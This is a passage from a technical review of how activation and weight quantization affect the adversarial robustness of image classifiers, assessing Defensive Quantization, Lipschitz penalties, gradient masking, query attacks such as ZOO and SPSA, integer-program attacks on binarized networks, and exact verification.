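Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2-bit activations and added a third network that uses ReLU6 instead of tanh. ReLU6 outputs 0 for negative inputs, leaves inputs between 0 and 6 unchanged, and outputs 6 for anything larger. It takes less computation than tanh on phones and other small devices. All three networks had PGD training, as did the VGG-16 used to generate the transferred images.

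| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The white-box result for tanh is close to the 70.51% that Rakin and colleagues reported for fixed thresholds, so the reproduction worked. But tanh quantization raised accuracy under the white-box attack by 20 points while lowering it under the transfer attack by 4. In the other two networks, the white-box attack does more damage than the transfer attack, as is normal. Lin and colleagues did not reproduce the version with learned thresholds, although its transfer results already suggested masking.

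ReLU6 quantization neither masked the gradient nor made the network more robust. The quantized network's slightly lower accuracy under attack partly reflects its lower accuracy on ordinary images. Under white-box PGD, it kept 62% of its ordinary accuracy, almost the same as the full-precision network's 61%.

The two quantized networks had the same number of bits and the same training, so Lin and colleagues attributed the masking to tanh. Its derivative is 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at 3. PGD ignores the gradient's overall size, so shrinking every part of it equally would not hinder the attack. But a saturated unit contributes about a hundredth as much to the gradient as an unsaturated one, so the attack probably followed the few unsaturated units. Rounding can also cause masking without tanh. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*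 traces severe masking to quantized activations in other networks.

### Error amplification

Lin and colleagues found that ordinary activation quantization made networks easier to fool in most of their experiments. Rounding removes some changes and enlarges others, as in the earlier 2-bit example. If the permitted values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, an activation of 0.62 rounds to 2/3. Lowering it to 0.59 leaves the rounded value the same, but lowering it to 0.49 makes it round to 1/3, so a change of 0.13 becomes one of 0.33.

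An attack with an epsilon of 8 changes pixels by only about 3% of their range. But each layer can enlarge the perturbation, so the rounding steps deeper in the network receive bigger changes than the first one. Lin and colleagues call this the error amplification effect.

They measured it on 128 CIFAR-10 test images and their adversarial versions. For the activations $A$ of the original image and $A^{adv}$ of the altered one, they calculated the relative distance

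$$D(A, A^{adv}) = \frac{\|A - A^{adv}\|_2}{\|A\|_2}$$

after the first convolutional layer of a Wide ResNet, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance when epsilon was small and increased it when epsilon was above 3. In a quantized VGG-16 the distance also grew with depth, and it grew more with fewer bits.

The crossing point depends on how the activations are distributed. With 3 bits and a range of 0 to 6, the step is 0.857. If the activations were spread evenly and each changed by 0.1, about one in nine would jump by a full step. The average change would still be 0.1, but the root-mean-square change, which gives more weight to large jumps, would rise to 0.29, so rounding would enlarge even very small perturbations. In the experiment, rounding probably reduced small perturbations because many activations are close to zero after ReLU6, and anything below 0.43 rounds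 to 0. Larger perturbations push some of those activations over that threshold.

Ordinary 5-bit quantization barely changed the Wide ResNet's accuracy on unaltered images, which went from 94.8% to 94.7%, but it lowered accuracy under FGSM at an epsilon of 8 from 39.3% to 30.2%. The same quantization lowered VGG-16's accuracy under FGSM by about 25 points.

The full-precision Wide ResNet with 39.3% accuracy under FGSM had only 1% under PGD, so it was not robust even before quantization. Nearly all of its test images already had adversarial versions within the perturbation limit, and quantization increased the number that a single step could find.

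In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) found a similar pattern in networks for microcontrollers, where rounding weakened small perturbations and could amplify larger ones. They criticise Lin and colleagues for not making clear which devices their results apply to, because graphics processors and microcontrollers use different quantization schemes and very different networks. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites work by Gorsline, Smith and Merkel that suggests a critical attack strength at which quantization has little or no effect on accuracy. This would be consistent with quantization removing noise below that strength and amplifying it above.

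### Controlling the Lipschitz constant

Lin and colleagues designed Defensive Quantization to keep perturbations small enough for rounding to remove them. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number $k$ such that

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le k\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for every pair of inputs. If $k$ is 3, no change to the input can produce a change more than three times as large in the output. For layers applied one after another, the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants:

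$$\text{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} \text{Lip}(\phi_i)$$

With 28 layers, a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 per layer allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of about 165. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the perturbation cannot grow, and the network is called non-expansive.

For a linear layer and Euclidean distances, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix $W$. Calculating it at every training step would take too long. If the rows of $W$ are orthogonal and have length 1, all of its singular values are 1, so Defensive Quantization adds a penalty that pushes the weights towards this condition:

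$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l} \|W_l^T W_l - I\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A layer with singular values 1.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of $(2.25-1)^2 + (0.25-1)^2 = 2.125$ before multiplying by $\beta/2$. Training lowers the first value towards 1 but also raises the second, even though the second was already harmless.

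$W^TW$ cannot equal the identity when $W$ has more columns than rows, as the weight matrix of a convolutional layer usually does once its filters are laid out as a matrix. The correct condition for orthogonal rows is $WW^T = I$, but the penalties for the two conditions differ only by a constant, so they have the same effect on training.

The penalty comes from *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to full-precision networks as a separate correction to the weights after each training step. Lin and colleagues put it in the loss instead. Both groups also combined the branches of residual networks with a weighted average rather than a sum, because adding two branches can double a perturbation even if neither branch enlarges it.

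### What the penalty does not guarantee

A non-expansive network would be a strong basis for a defence, but the theory does not guarantee that the networks Lin and colleagues trained are non-expansive. A convolution uses each input value several times. For a one-dimensional filter of width $2k+1$, Cisse and colleagues show that orthonormal rows limit the layer's Lipschitz constant only to at most $\sqrt{2k+1}$, and they divide the layer's output by that amount. By the same reasoning, the bound for a 3 by 3 filter on an image is 3. Lin and colleagues do not describe such a division. Their layers also include batch normalization, which rescales each channel and can enlarge a perturbation.

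Rounding itself has no Lipschitz constant. Every function with one is continuous, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, and rounding jumps at its thresholds. For a quantizer $Q$ with step size $s$, the best general limit is

$$|Q(x) - Q(x')| \le |x - x'| + s$$

so an arbitrarily small change can become a change of $s$. With 1-bit activations between 0 and 6, $s$ is 6. The penalty can make it less likely that an activation crosses a threshold, but it cannot limit the damage when one does.

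The penalty also controls Euclidean distance, while FGSM has a limit on each pixel. Cisse and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and explain that robustness in the max norm would require keeping the sum of the absolute weights in each row below 1. The difference matters because many small pixel changes add up to a long perturbation. For a network with a known Euclidean constant $L$, Brau and colleagues give a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction:

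$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{largest logit} - \text{second-largest logit}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

On CIFAR-10, an FGSM perturbation with an epsilon of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. Even if $L$ were 1, the largest logit would have to exceed the next one by 2.46 for this formula to rule out a successful attack. A small $L$ does not by itself make a network robust, because halving every logit halves both $L$ and the gap between the logits but leaves the network just as easy to fool.

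Lin and colleagues report no Lipschitz constants or certified radii, so the evidence for Defensive Quantization consists of the attacks it withstood. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) objects more generally that methods which control the constant layer by layer during training may improve measured robustness, but the constant of the finished network is either unknown or too large to be useful.

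### Separating the penalty from the rounding

In their first comparison, Lin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with different penalty strengths and activation precisions, then attacked them with white-box FGSM at an epsilon of 8. Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
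| None | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

The penalty alone raised the full-precision network's accuracy from 39.3% to 49.1%. The best quantized network reached 51.8%, so quantization accounted for at most 2.7 points of the total 12.5-point gain.

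Even this small contribution depends on choosing the best of five bit widths after seeing the test results. Averaged over all five, quantization lowered accuracy by 1.1 points at the weakest penalty, made no difference at the middle one and raised it by 1.8 points at the strongest. Seven of the fifteen quantized networks with a penalty did worse than full precision, although Lin and colleagues write that the quantized models consistently did better. The best network at the strongest penalty had 5 bits, which doesn't fit their explanation that fewer bits should help because coarser rounding removes larger perturbations.

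The penalty restored the accuracy on unaltered images that ordinary quantization had lost. With 1-bit activations, accuracy was 42.0% without the penalty and 95.2% with even the weakest penalty, slightly above the 94.8% of the ordinary full-precision network. Lin and colleagues attribute the recovery to the smaller range of the activations, fewer of which now exceed the quantizer's limits.

They tested this explanation with two 4-bit networks, one that cut off activations at 1 and the other at 6. The two designs are mathematically equivalent, because the layers before and after can compensate for the difference in scale. Ordinary quantization nevertheless gave 93.49% accuracy with a limit of 1 and 94.41% with a limit of 6. Defensive Quantization gave 95.14% and 95.09%. Developers could therefore use the penalty even if it does not protect against attacks.

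### Results under PGD and transfer attacks

For their main comparison, Lin and colleagues used 1-bit activations and a $\beta$ of 0.002, which had worked best against FGSM in a separate test. They combined Defensive Quantization with ordinary training, feature squeezing and two kinds of adversarial training. These are the CIFAR-10 results at an epsilon of 8, rounded to whole percentages as in the original:

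| Training | FGSM | PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 1% | 63% | 64% |
| Ordinary, with Defensive Quantization | 53% | 4% | 59% | 50% |
| Feature squeezing | 35% | 2% | 62% | 70% |
| Feature squeezing, with Defensive Quantization | 48% | 6% | 62% | 70% |
| R+FGSM | 52% | 43% | 89% | 91% |
| R+FGSM, with Defensive Quantization | 63% | 50% | 91% | 92% |
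| PGD | 46% | 44% | 83% | 83% |
| PGD, with Defensive Quantization | 53% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, Defensive Quantization raised accuracy under FGSM by 14 points, but accuracy under PGD was only 4%. Almost every image that the model classified correctly after FGSM's single step still had an adversarial version within the same perturbation limit. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 10%.

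The transfer results on CIFAR-10 also contradict the paper's claim of a consistent improvement in black-box robustness. For the ordinarily trained network, the defence lowered accuracy from 63% to 59% under transferred FGSM and from 64% to 50% under transferred PGD. At an epsilon of 16, it lowered accuracy under transferred PGD from 42% to 27%. PGD images made on VGG-16 reduced the defended network's accuracy slightly more than FGSM with the network's own gradient did, which is another reason not to rely on the FGSM result. White-box PGD was still by far the strongest attack, so the gradient was useful to an attacker who took several steps.

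At an epsilon of 2, accuracy under PGD rose from 56% to 62%. This could be a real but limited benefit, since small perturbations are the ones that rounding is supposed to remove. But the attack was very short. Lin and colleagues set the number of PGD steps to

$$\lfloor \min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\epsilon) \rfloor$$

with a step size of 1. At an epsilon of 2, this gives just two steps.

Defensive Quantization produced more convincing gains when combined with adversarial training. At an epsilon of 8, it raised accuracy under PGD from 43% to 50% after R+FGSM training and from 44% to 50% after PGD training. On SVHN, accuracy after R+FGSM training rose from 30% to 47%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also rose, from 91.6% to 94.0% with R+FGSM training and from 86.6% to 87.5% with PGD training.

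The formula gives ten PGD steps at this epsilon. That is few for a network with 1-bit activations, because PGD needs later steps to correct errors in the straight-through gradient. Even with 20 steps, Gupta and Ajanthan could not break some binarized networks until they rescaled the logits. Lin and colleagues did not try rescaled logits, several random starts or a gradient-free attack on these networks.

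The R+FGSM result looks especially doubtful. With Defensive Quantization, this one-step training reached 50%, the same as PGD training, and was 6.5 points more accurate on ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues had already found that a network trained on R+FGSM could do well against that attack but fail against 20-step PGD. The improvement after PGD training is less doubtful because the network was trained on a stronger attack.

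The transfer attacks could not show whether the adversarially trained networks had masked gradients. Lin and colleagues made the images on a separate VGG-16 that apparently had no adversarial training, and such images often do little harm to an adversarially trained network. The full-precision network with PGD training kept 83% accuracy against them. In the earlier comparison of tanh and ReLU6, where the substitute also had PGD training, a similar network kept only 65.58%. A PGD-trained substitute would have been a better test.

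The main comparison also leaves out a full-precision network with the penalty, so it cannot show whether quantization contributed to the gains of 6 or 7 points.

### Later evidence

Seven years later, no one seems to have published a test of the complete method under AutoAttack or an attack adapted to it. *Defending with Errors* (2022) reports that its own method, which uses deliberately inexact arithmetic, was almost twice as robust to transfer attacks as "Defensive Quantization". But it describes the competing network only as a 4-bit model trained with DoReFa-Net, a standard quantization method, and mentions no Lipschitz penalty. The result may therefore reflect ordinary quantization more than the method of Lin and colleagues.

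In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) provide a partial substitute for the missing comparison between rounding and full precision. They trained and quantized a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in many ways, without a Lipschitz penalty, and attacked every version with PGD at an epsilon of 8/255. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 0.02% or less at every precision, so there was no robustness for quantization to reduce or improve.

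Adversarially trained networks behaved differently, and in most settings the number of bits mattered little:

| How Li and colleagues quantized the network | Full precision | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded after adversarial training | 46.43% | 46.58% | 47.74% | 47.84% |
| Adversarial training during quantization, from random weights | 46.83% | 46.79% | 46.48% | 45.83% |
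| Adversarial training during quantization, from robust weights | 46.34% | 47.36% | 47.57% | 48.48% |
| Adversarial training during quantization, from ordinarily trained weights | 41.25% | 36.89% | 37.14% | 50.29% |

The exception was the network that started from ordinarily trained weights. Rounding it to 8 or 6 bits lowered its accuracy under attack by about 4 points. Rounding it to 4 bits raised that accuracy by 9 points but left it with only 64.95% accuracy on ordinary images. In the other three settings, rounding both weights and activations changed accuracy under attack by between -1.0 and +2.1 points. If rounding had similarly little effect on Lin and colleagues' networks, most of their gain after adversarial training came from the Lipschitz penalty. This inference is uncertain because the effect of rounding depended on the starting weights, and because Li and colleagues used a smaller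 network and did not test 1-bit activations.

Li and colleagues tested a network that had not been adversarially trained against 20-step PGD, with epsilon reduced to 1/255. Rounding the activations to 2 bits raised its accuracy by 33.47 points, while rounding the weights to 2 bits raised it by only 7.31 points. These results agree with the first-layer measurement by Lin and colleagues, in which rounding removed small perturbations. Part of both gains could come from gradients that are less useful to the attack, which Gupta and Ajanthan found even in networks where only the weights were binarized.

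Several later methods use Lipschitz constants to limit the harm from quantization. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) measures the Lipschitz constant of each layer's rounding error, the difference between the rounded weight matrix and the original. A constant above 1 means that the layer may amplify the error. The constants were largest in the last few layers, especially the final one. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) uses such constants to choose a quantization setting for each layer. It reports that quantized, adversarially trained networks regained the robustness of their full-precision versions. This aim is more modest than Defensive Quantization's, because the robustness comes from the training and the method is only meant to preserve it.

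*Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network* (2022) trains a binarized network to have nearly the same Lipschitz constant as its full-precision counterpart. This may prevent binarization from amplifying errors further, but ordinary full-precision networks are already easy to fool, so there is no reason to expect a binarized network with the same constant to be much safer.

*Gradient $\ell_1$ Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) argues that penalties on weights are well defined only for two-dimensional matrices, so they can't be applied to convolutional filters without reshaping them. It penalises the sum of the absolute gradient values instead. By the same linear approximation that leads to FGSM, if rounding changes each value by at most $\delta$, the loss can rise by about $\delta$ times that sum. The penalty is meant to keep the network accurate after its weights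 and activations are quantized, where the errors come from rounding and are not chosen by an attacker to maximise the loss.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* extends the error amplification argument to language models. It argues that rounding errors usually cancel out in normal use, but that an adversarial perturbation combines with them at each layer and grows over dozens of layers. This requires the perturbation and the rounding errors to push in the same direction in layer after layer. An attacker might find such a perturbation by searching, but rounding does not automatically produce this alignment. In the image experiments, rounding removed some perturbations and enlarged others, so the argument needs measurements on language models before it can support a general claim that quantization makes them less robust.

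## Tests of quantized networks that need no gradient

A gradient attack on a network with rounded activations has to replace the rounding step's zero derivative with an approximation. If the attack fails, either the network is robust or the approximation was poor. Tests that use no gradient can help determine which.

Tests that need no gradient differ in what they can prove. A query attack runs the network on chosen inputs and looks only at the outputs. If it finds adversarial inputs that FGSM and PGD missed, the network is not robust, but failing to find any does not prove that it is. An exact solver considers every permitted input and, if it finishes, returns either an adversarial input or a proof that none exists. Faster verification methods calculate bounds on the network's outputs. They can prove that an image is safe, but a failed proof does not mean that an adversarial input exists.

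### Estimating slopes with ZOO and SPSA

Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced zeroth order optimization (ZOO), the attack that failed on Rakin and colleagues' quantized networks, in 2017. It estimates the slope for one pixel at a time, using a nudge of size $h$ in each direction:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 for pixel $i$ and 0 for every other pixel, and $F$ is the quantity the attacker wants to lower. Estimating the whole gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, two for each input value.

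ZOO is a version of Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack in which $F$ is the correct class's log probability minus the highest log probability of any other class. This equals the difference between the two classes' logits, so large logits do not flatten $F$ unless the computer has already rounded one of the probabilities to 0.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed an attack in 2018 that uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). SPSA moves every pixel at once, each up or down at random:

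$$\hat{g} = \frac{F(x + \delta v) - F(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Each entry of $v$ is +1 or -1, and $\delta$ is the size of the move. Suppose $F$ has a slope of 3 for one pixel and -1 for another. If both pixels move up, the fraction is 3 - 1 = 2, so the estimate is 2 for both. If the first moves up and the second down, the fraction is 3 + 1 = 4, so the estimate is 4 for the first and -4 for the second. The two estimates average to 3 and -1, the true slopes. Each estimate takes only two queries, regardless of the number of pixels. Because single estimates are noisy, the attack averages a batch of them before each step. The attack keeps every pixel within epsilon of its original value.

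### Weight-only and full quantization

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre ran both query attacks on quantized networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, quantizing either the weights alone or both the weights and the activations to 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits. They kept the first and last layers at full precision.

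FGSM, the basic iterative method and SPSA had an epsilon of 0.03. Carlini and Wagner's attack and ZOO had no such limit, so the table gives the average Euclidean length of their successful perturbations in brackets. Each attack except FGSM used 1,000 random test images. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Ordinary images | FGSM | Basic iterative | SPSA | Carlini and Wagner | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
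| Full precision | 89% | 12% | 7% | 0% | 3% (0.58) | 0% (0.72) |
| Weights only, 1 bit | 88% | 11% | 7% | 0% | 5% (0.57) | 0% (0.75) |
| Weights only, 2 bits | 88% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 6% (0.60) | 0% (0.74) |
| Weights only, 3 bits | 88% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 5% (0.61) | 0% (0.72) |
| Weights only, 4 bits | 88% | 19% | 8% | 0% | 6% (0.62) | 0% (0.73) |
| Weights and activations, 1 bit | 79% | 66% | 66% | 16% | 11% (0.78) | 56% (0.10) |
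| Weights and activations, 2 bits | 87% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 6% (0.60) | 83% (0.13) |
| Weights and activations, 3 bits | 88% | 17% | 11% | 0% | 9% (0.55) | 76% (0.24) |
| Weights and activations, 4 bits | 88% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 5% (0.60) | 73% (1.09) |

Rounding only the weights gave no apparent robustness. Accuracies and perturbation lengths were close to those at full precision, and SPSA fooled all of these networks on every image. Gupta and Ajanthan later found that CIFAR-10 networks with binarized weights could keep up to 58% accuracy under FGSM, whereas the binarized-weight network here kept 11%. The size of the logits probably explains the difference. Bernhard and colleagues found that the logits had almost the same variance in their weight-quantized networks as in their full-precision ones, so the softmax was no more saturated than usual and the gradient remained useful.

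The fully binarized network kept 66% accuracy under FGSM but only 16% under SPSA at the same epsilon, so at least 50 points of its apparent robustness were due to weak attacks. The basic iterative method did no better than FGSM, partly because of its settings. Its 100 steps of 0.0003 add up to exactly 0.03, the limit on each pixel's change, so a pixel could reach that limit only if every step moved it the same way. When the gradient kept changing sign, the steps partly cancelled out. The method's successful perturbations of this network had an average length of 1.01, compared with 1.65 for FGSM.

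The remaining 16% accuracy is an upper limit on the network's robustness, since SPSA ran for only 100 iterations. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered accuracy to 11%, but the largest pixel change in its successful images averaged 0.08, well above the epsilon of the other attacks.

Results on SVHN followed the same pattern, with somewhat more accuracy left under SPSA:

| Network | Ordinary images | FGSM | Basic iterative | SPSA | Carlini and Wagner | ZOO |
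|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 96% | 29% | 5% | 1% | 2% (0.64) | 0% (0.91) |
| Weights and activations, 1 bit | 89% | 78% | 79% | 40% | 6% (1.02) | 82% (0.07) |
| Weights and activations, 2 bits | 95% | 39% | 11% | 14% | 3% (0.67) | 93% (0.10) |
| Weights and activations, 3 bits | 95% | 37% | 11% | 7% | 2% (0.66) | 94% (0.11) |
| Weights and activations, 4 bits | 95% | 40% | 10% | 4% | 2% (0.68) | 93% (0.38) |

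The networks with only their weights quantized had between 1% and 4% accuracy under SPSA and 0% under ZOO. With rounded activations, accuracy under SPSA rose steadily as the number of bits fell. Coarser rounding could have made the networks slightly more robust, or it may only have made the gradients harder to estimate.

### Why ZOO fails on rounded activations

ZOO reduced the accuracy of every network with unrounded activations to zero, but left the fully quantized ones with 56% to 94%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which gets its gradient from the straight-through estimator, made the fully quantized networks misclassify nearly every image, so testing with ZOO alone would overstate how well rounding activations works as a defence.

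The failure comes from estimating the slope by nudging one pixel at a time. If the nudge pushes no activation across a threshold, the estimated slope is zero, as in the tests by Rakin and colleagues. If it does push one across, the estimate is far too large. Suppose an activation equals a pixel's value and the network rounds it to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Nudging a pixel at 0.4995 up by 0.001 gives 0.5005, which rounds to 2/3, and nudging it down by 0.001 gives 0.4985, which rounds to 1/3. The estimated slope is 0.333/0.002, or about 167, although the average slope of the rounding function is 1.

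SPSA moved every pixel by 0.01 in these tests. Moving the whole image by a larger amount pushes many activations across their thresholds in the same query, and the separate jumps partly average out. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that SPSA succeeded where ZOO failed because it was designed for noisy functions of this kind.

When ZOO fooled a fully quantized network, it usually needed only a very small perturbation. Bernhard and colleagues argue that this is because ZOO had a more accurate gradient than the straight-through estimator around those images. This explanation does not fit the 4-bit CIFAR-10 network, where ZOO's successful perturbations averaged 1.09 and those of Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.60. A simpler explanation for the small perturbations is that the average includes only successes, and an attack that usually fails will succeed mainly on images that were already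 close to a class boundary.

### Transfer between bit widths

The same researchers made adversarial images on networks of one bit width and tested them on networks of another. Each row of this table gives the network they used to make the FGSM images, and each column gives a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on those images. The 1-bit to 4-bit target networks had both weights and activations rounded.

| Source network | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
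|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 12% | 58% | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Weights only, 1 bit | 33% | 61% | 37% | 42% | 36% |
| Weights and activations, 1 bit | 82% | 66% | 81% | 72% | 80% |
| Weights and activations, 2 bits | 45% | 60% | 19% | 44% | 37% |

The fully binarized network did worse on images from any of the other three sources than on those made with its own gradient, which is another sign of masking. Images made with its gradient hardly lowered the other networks' accuracy. Unlike in the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the basic iterative method sometimes transferred better than FGSM. When the images were made on the full-precision network, the 4-bit network's accuracy was 26% under the basic iterative method and 40% under FGSM.

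Bernhard and colleagues give two reasons for the weak transfer. Rounding can erase small changes, and the gradients of networks with different bit widths were nearly orthogonal.

Neither reason shows that rounding was responsible, because the comparison did not include a second full-precision network. The researchers trained a separate network at each bit width, and adversarial images often fail to transfer between separately trained networks even when neither is quantized. The FGSM images made on the full-precision network also left the networks with only rounded weights at 38% to 42% accuracy, about the same as the 2-bit to 4-bit networks with rounded activations. In the earlier EEGNet test, where the 8-bit version was made by rounding an already trained network, the images transferred almost perfectly.

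Bernhard and colleagues also tried using the weak transfer as a defence. They combined the full-precision network with the four fully quantized ones and accepted a label only if enough networks agreed, at least four of the five for CIFAR-10 and all five for SVHN. The ensemble refused to label 13% of ordinary images on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, it still accepted a wrong label for 56% of the images that the basic iterative method made on the full-precision network. On SVHN, it stopped more than 80% of such images. The researchers acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device works, and the later attack on EMPIR, another ensemble of mixed bit widths, supports this.

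### An integer program for binarized networks

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) attacked fully connected networks with binarized weights and hidden activations in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*. They described the network's arithmetic exactly instead of estimating its gradients. The attacker picks a target class and searches for the perturbation within epsilon that maximises the target's output minus the output of the class the network currently predicts.

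Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total $a$. A variable $h$ records the unit's decision, with 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one. If $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest totals the unit could have, two inequalities connect the total to the decision:

$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1-h)$$

Suppose the total $a$ can range from -50 to 50. The inequalities restrict $a$ to between -50 and 0 if $h$ is 0, and to between 0 and 50 if $h$ is 1. The next layer receives $2h - 1$, which is -1 or +1. Everything else in the network is linear, so the attack becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which commercial solvers exist.

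If the solver finishes, it has found the best possible perturbation. If that perturbation still leaves the target class's output below the predicted class's, no permitted change can make the network predict the target. But the number of possible combinations of hidden-unit outputs doubles with each added unit. At an epsilon of 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds per image for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and 777 seconds with 200 units per layer. At larger epsilons, most runs reached the half-hour time limit.

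### A layer-by-layer shortcut

To attack larger networks, Khalil and colleagues developed IProp, which splits the problem into layers and works backwards:

1. For each unit in the last hidden layer, find the value, -1 or +1, that would favour the target class.
2. Keep the units that already have their ideal value and add a small random group of others to change.
3. Solve a small integer program for the layer before, choosing values that produce as many of the wanted ones as possible. Repeat this back to the first hidden layer.
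4. Find a perturbation within epsilon that produces as many of the wanted first-layer values as possible.
5. Run the real network on the perturbed image, keep the perturbation if it improves on the best so far, and start again.

The second step matters because epsilon limits only the input. If the attack targeted every ideal value at once, no permitted perturbation could produce them. IProp starts by trying to change 5% of the layer's units, and halves this number after five rounds without improvement. When several solutions for a layer are equally good, it chooses the one closest to the layer's current values. For layers of 100 to 500 units, the solver took a few seconds on each of these smaller problems.

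Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with a repeated version of FGSM on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They used networks with two to five hidden layers and always targeted the second most likely class. IProp changed the prediction more often for nearly every network and epsilon. FGSM mostly stopped improving after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later.

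This version of FGSM used the gradient of the difference between two outputs, without a softmax, so saturation cannot explain its failures. The straight-through gradient is the more likely cause. When the researchers varied a single input of a small binarized network, the network's outputs changed quite differently from those of the smooth approximation that FGSM used. The gradient was still somewhat useful, because IProp often had a higher success rate when it started from a perturbation that FGSM had found in five seconds.

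Unlike the full program, IProp can show that a network is vulnerable at an image but cannot prove that it is robust there, as *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) notes. The attack is also limited to small networks. The largest it attacked had two layers of 500 units each, and all of them classified small greyscale images.

### Why proofs do not survive rounding

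Verification aims to prove that no permitted change to an input alters the network's answer, whereas an attack searches for such a change. Most verification tools assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that quantization can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust. They also found that a network can gain robustness and lose it again as the number of bits increases.

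A single activation is enough to show how. Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever an activation is above 0.41. For a certain image the activation is 0.45, and an attacker can move it anywhere between 0.42 and 0.48. With exact arithmetic the network is robust at this image. Rounding the activation to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 gives:

| Precision | Lowest value the attacker can produce | Robust at this image |
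|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.420 | yes |
| 3 bits | 3/7 = 0.429 | yes |
| 4 bits | 6/15 = 0.400 | no |
| 5 bits | 13/31 = 0.419 | yes |

If the answer depended on exceeding 0.425 instead, the exact network would be vulnerable, but the 3-bit one would be robust, because every value from 0.42 to 0.48 rounds to 0.429. A proof or an attack at one precision therefore may not hold at another, so testing 4-bit and 8-bit versions does not establish whether a 6-bit version is robust.

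Rounding errors are far larger in networks with 4 to 8 bits, but they can matter even in ordinary 32-bit networks. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe how Jia and Rinard exploited tiny rounding errors to fool a network that a verifier had proved robust under exact arithmetic.

### How hard exact verification is

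A verifier for a quantized network has to model the calculation the device performs. Giacobbe and colleagues translated this calculation, bit by bit, into a logical formula and gave it to a general-purpose solver. Henzinger and colleagues made the formula easier to solve. They worked out the range of values each unit could take, then used these ranges to remove cases that could never occur and to store each number in as few bits as possible. They also reused multiplications, for example by doubling 3x to get 6x.

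They tested the method on a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters. Its inputs are whole numbers, and the radius is the most that any of them may change:

| Radius | MNIST, earlier method | MNIST, improved method | Fashion-MNIST, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100.0% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 40.9% |

These are the shares of images for which the solver reached an answer in time. That answer could be an adversarial input, so they are not certified accuracies, which are the shares of test images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly. Most of the improvement came from the range analysis. On MNIST the full method solved 318 problems, compared with 107 without the range analysis and 88 without the simplified activation function that relies on it. Leaving out either of the other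 two improvements reduced the total by at most three.

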